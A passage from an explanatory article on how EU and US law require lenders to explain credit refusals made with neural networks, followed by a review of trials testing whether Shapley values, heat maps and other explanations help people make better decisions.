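In April 2026, the bureau also amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three changes. The rule now excludes claims based on disparate impact, where a neutral-looking policy disadvantages a protected group. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special lending programmes for particular groups. None of the three affects the duty to give reasons. A lawsuit against the amended rule was still under way in August, according to Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage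 Banking Update* (2026).

National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* reports that a May 2026 rule also removed denial reasons from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. Business applicants can still obtain reasons, but the CFPB will not collect the data it could use to spot a lender giving hundreds of firms the same implausible reason.

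### When a loan officer makes the final decision

The GDPR right is weakest when a person decides with a network's help. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act addresses this situation. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies that use AI, explains that the article covers decisions based on an AI system's output even if a person is involved, and that it leaves the GDPR's rights intact. The article applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include those for credit assessment. People seriously affected by a decision based on one of these systems can ask the organisation that used it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

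It is less clear when they can start asking. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. The amended *Article 113* keeps a general starting date of 2 August 2026, with exceptions. Article 86 is not among the exceptions reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so the right appears to apply already. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply to the Annex III uses only from 2 December 2027. Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' briefings, lists credit assessment among the uses with the later date.

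A bank could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk before December 2027, so nobody can use the Article 86 right yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III and that lawmakers did not change that article's date when they moved others. The text supports both arguments. In the meantime, the applicant has a firm claim only if the refusal counts as solely automated under the GDPR.

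A loan officer's involvement also changes what the bank has to explain. If the network scored A at −2 and an officer then confirmed the refusal because of a gap in A's employment, an attribution of the score covers only part of the decision. Under Regulation B's interpretation, if an applicant passes the scoring stage and an officer then refuses, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. It requires reasons from both stages if the score falls into a grey band and an officer refuses after further assessment.

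### The information behind each duty

The duties can be matched to what the bank would need in order to explain A's refusal:

| Duty | What A should learn | What the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, by way of changed data | A debt of 26,700 would have led to approval | A's record and a way to run the network |
| GDPR, procedure and principles | Which data the bank used and how | Knowledge of the network from its weights or from extensive testing |
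| Regulation B | The principal reasons, ideally no more than four | A's record, a way to run the network, and a reference population |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The network's role and the main elements of the decision | One of the above, plus the officer's own reasons |

None of these duties requires the bank to show A the weights. The bank may want to use them in its own calculations, especially if the network has thousands of inputs, but a lender that rents a closed model could still find a counterfactual by submitting changed applications. Only Regulation B's methods require a reference population. For a network, this means records that keep each applicant's values together, or a good model of such records, rather than one average per column.

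The duty to explain does not extend to the training data. The Vienna court had asked whether people should receive "information on the origin of the parameters or input variables". A trained network's parameters come from past loans, so a yes might have supported requests for training-data attribution. The Court of Justice answered in general terms, about how a company applied its procedure to the person's own data, and did not include information on the parameters' origin. A can therefore learn that debt led to the refusal, but has no evident right to learn which past loans led the network to count debt against applicants. A data protection authority can ask for more, since the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs for its tasks.

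Surrogates and explainer networks can help a bank draft an explanation, but they carry a legal risk. The bank must give the principles "actually applied" under EU law and the factors "actually considered or scored" under the US interpretation. A second model supplies neither unless someone checks it against the first. For A, the check is to submit the form to the first model again with the debt named in the draft. An explanation written by a language model needs the same check.

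### Do explanations improve decisions?

These laws are based on the assumption that explanations help people contest decisions or make better ones. A trial by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues offers little support for the idea that explanations help people make better decisions. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. They judged each case as "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

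The screen showed the model's score, the applicant's or patient's data, and a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. Software also generated short reasons from those values, such as "Age value of 70 is high", which appeared below the chart. Each participant saw explanations from several of the eight Shapley variants in random order, without knowing which variant was which. Some cases had no explanation.

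The table gives odds ratios, so a value of 1.58 for confidence means that the odds of a higher confidence rating were 58% greater than without an explanation. Clarity has no such baseline, so the clarity figures compare each variant with the average.

| Values for absent features | Correct decision | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Average record | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
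| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Product of marginals | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| From a counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered by outcome | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No variant reliably improved accuracy, and none made the slowest reviews faster. Confidence rose most with the conditional, counterfactual and average-record variants, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The model's mistakes affected accuracy far more than the explanations did. The odds of a correct decision fell steeply as the model's error grew (odds ratio 0.19), so the explanations evidently did little to help people notice when the score was wrong.

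However, the accuracy figures are imprecise and less certain than the finding on confidence. The standard error for the product of marginals puts its odds ratio anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.7, so the data are consistent with either a slight harm or a moderate benefit.

Two results matter for the legal duties. Filtering the reference population by outcome comes closest to Regulation B's comparison with narrowly approved applicants. It gave the most concentrated explanations, with most of the weight on a few features, but participants were more likely to find them confusing. Conditional values, which can assign importance to a feature that the model ignores, raised participants' confidence the most. The bank could not have detected these problems from standard computed measures of explanation quality, because none was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Concentrated explanations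 were associated with lower confidence.

The models were not neural networks, although small explainer networks produced the Shapley values. Only five participants did this work for a living, and the trial could not show what analysts learn over months of use.

#### Trials with neural networks

In a larger test, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians in the United States descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them for the cause. Some cases came with a neural network's predictions from chest X-rays, with or without heat maps of the areas that influenced the predictions.

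| Help given | Change in accuracy from 73.0% (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 |
| Sound model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 |
| Deliberately biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

Results were slightly better with heat maps in each pair, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. The heat maps didn't protect clinicians from the biased model, although one of the main hopes for heat maps is that they will expose models that rely on the wrong part of an image.

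Oliveira e Silva and colleagues cite earlier studies that fit their findings. In one, *Does the whole exceed its parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from neural language models that were about as accurate as they were. The models' help improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues note that earlier studies had found that explanations improved decisions, but only where the model alone did better than the person and model together, so people would have done best by always following the model.

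In *Ignore, trust, or negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to treat sepsis cases with recommendations from an AI system. Explanations generally raised the clinicians' confidence in the system. Many clinicians followed one part of a recommendation and delayed or dropped another, which a count of how often they agreed with the system would have missed.

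Explanations have been more useful for judging a model than for judging a single case. For example, nearly all participants who saw LIME's explanations spotted that the wolf classifier might be relying on snow. They saw several explanations of a model with one glaring fault, and their task was to find out what the model relied on. A fraud analyst or a doctor sees one explanation at a time and has to decide about a transaction or a patient.

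None of these trials included refused applicants, who need to know whether an entry on the form is wrong, whether the bank used something it shouldn't have, or what to change before applying again. They don't need to estimate their own risk more accurately than the bank. A fair test would give people different kinds of refusal letter and count how many spot a planted error or choose a change that gets the loan. A letter to A that just lists "debt", which Regulation B allows, might not help A choose such a change, because A could pay off 10,000 and be refused again.
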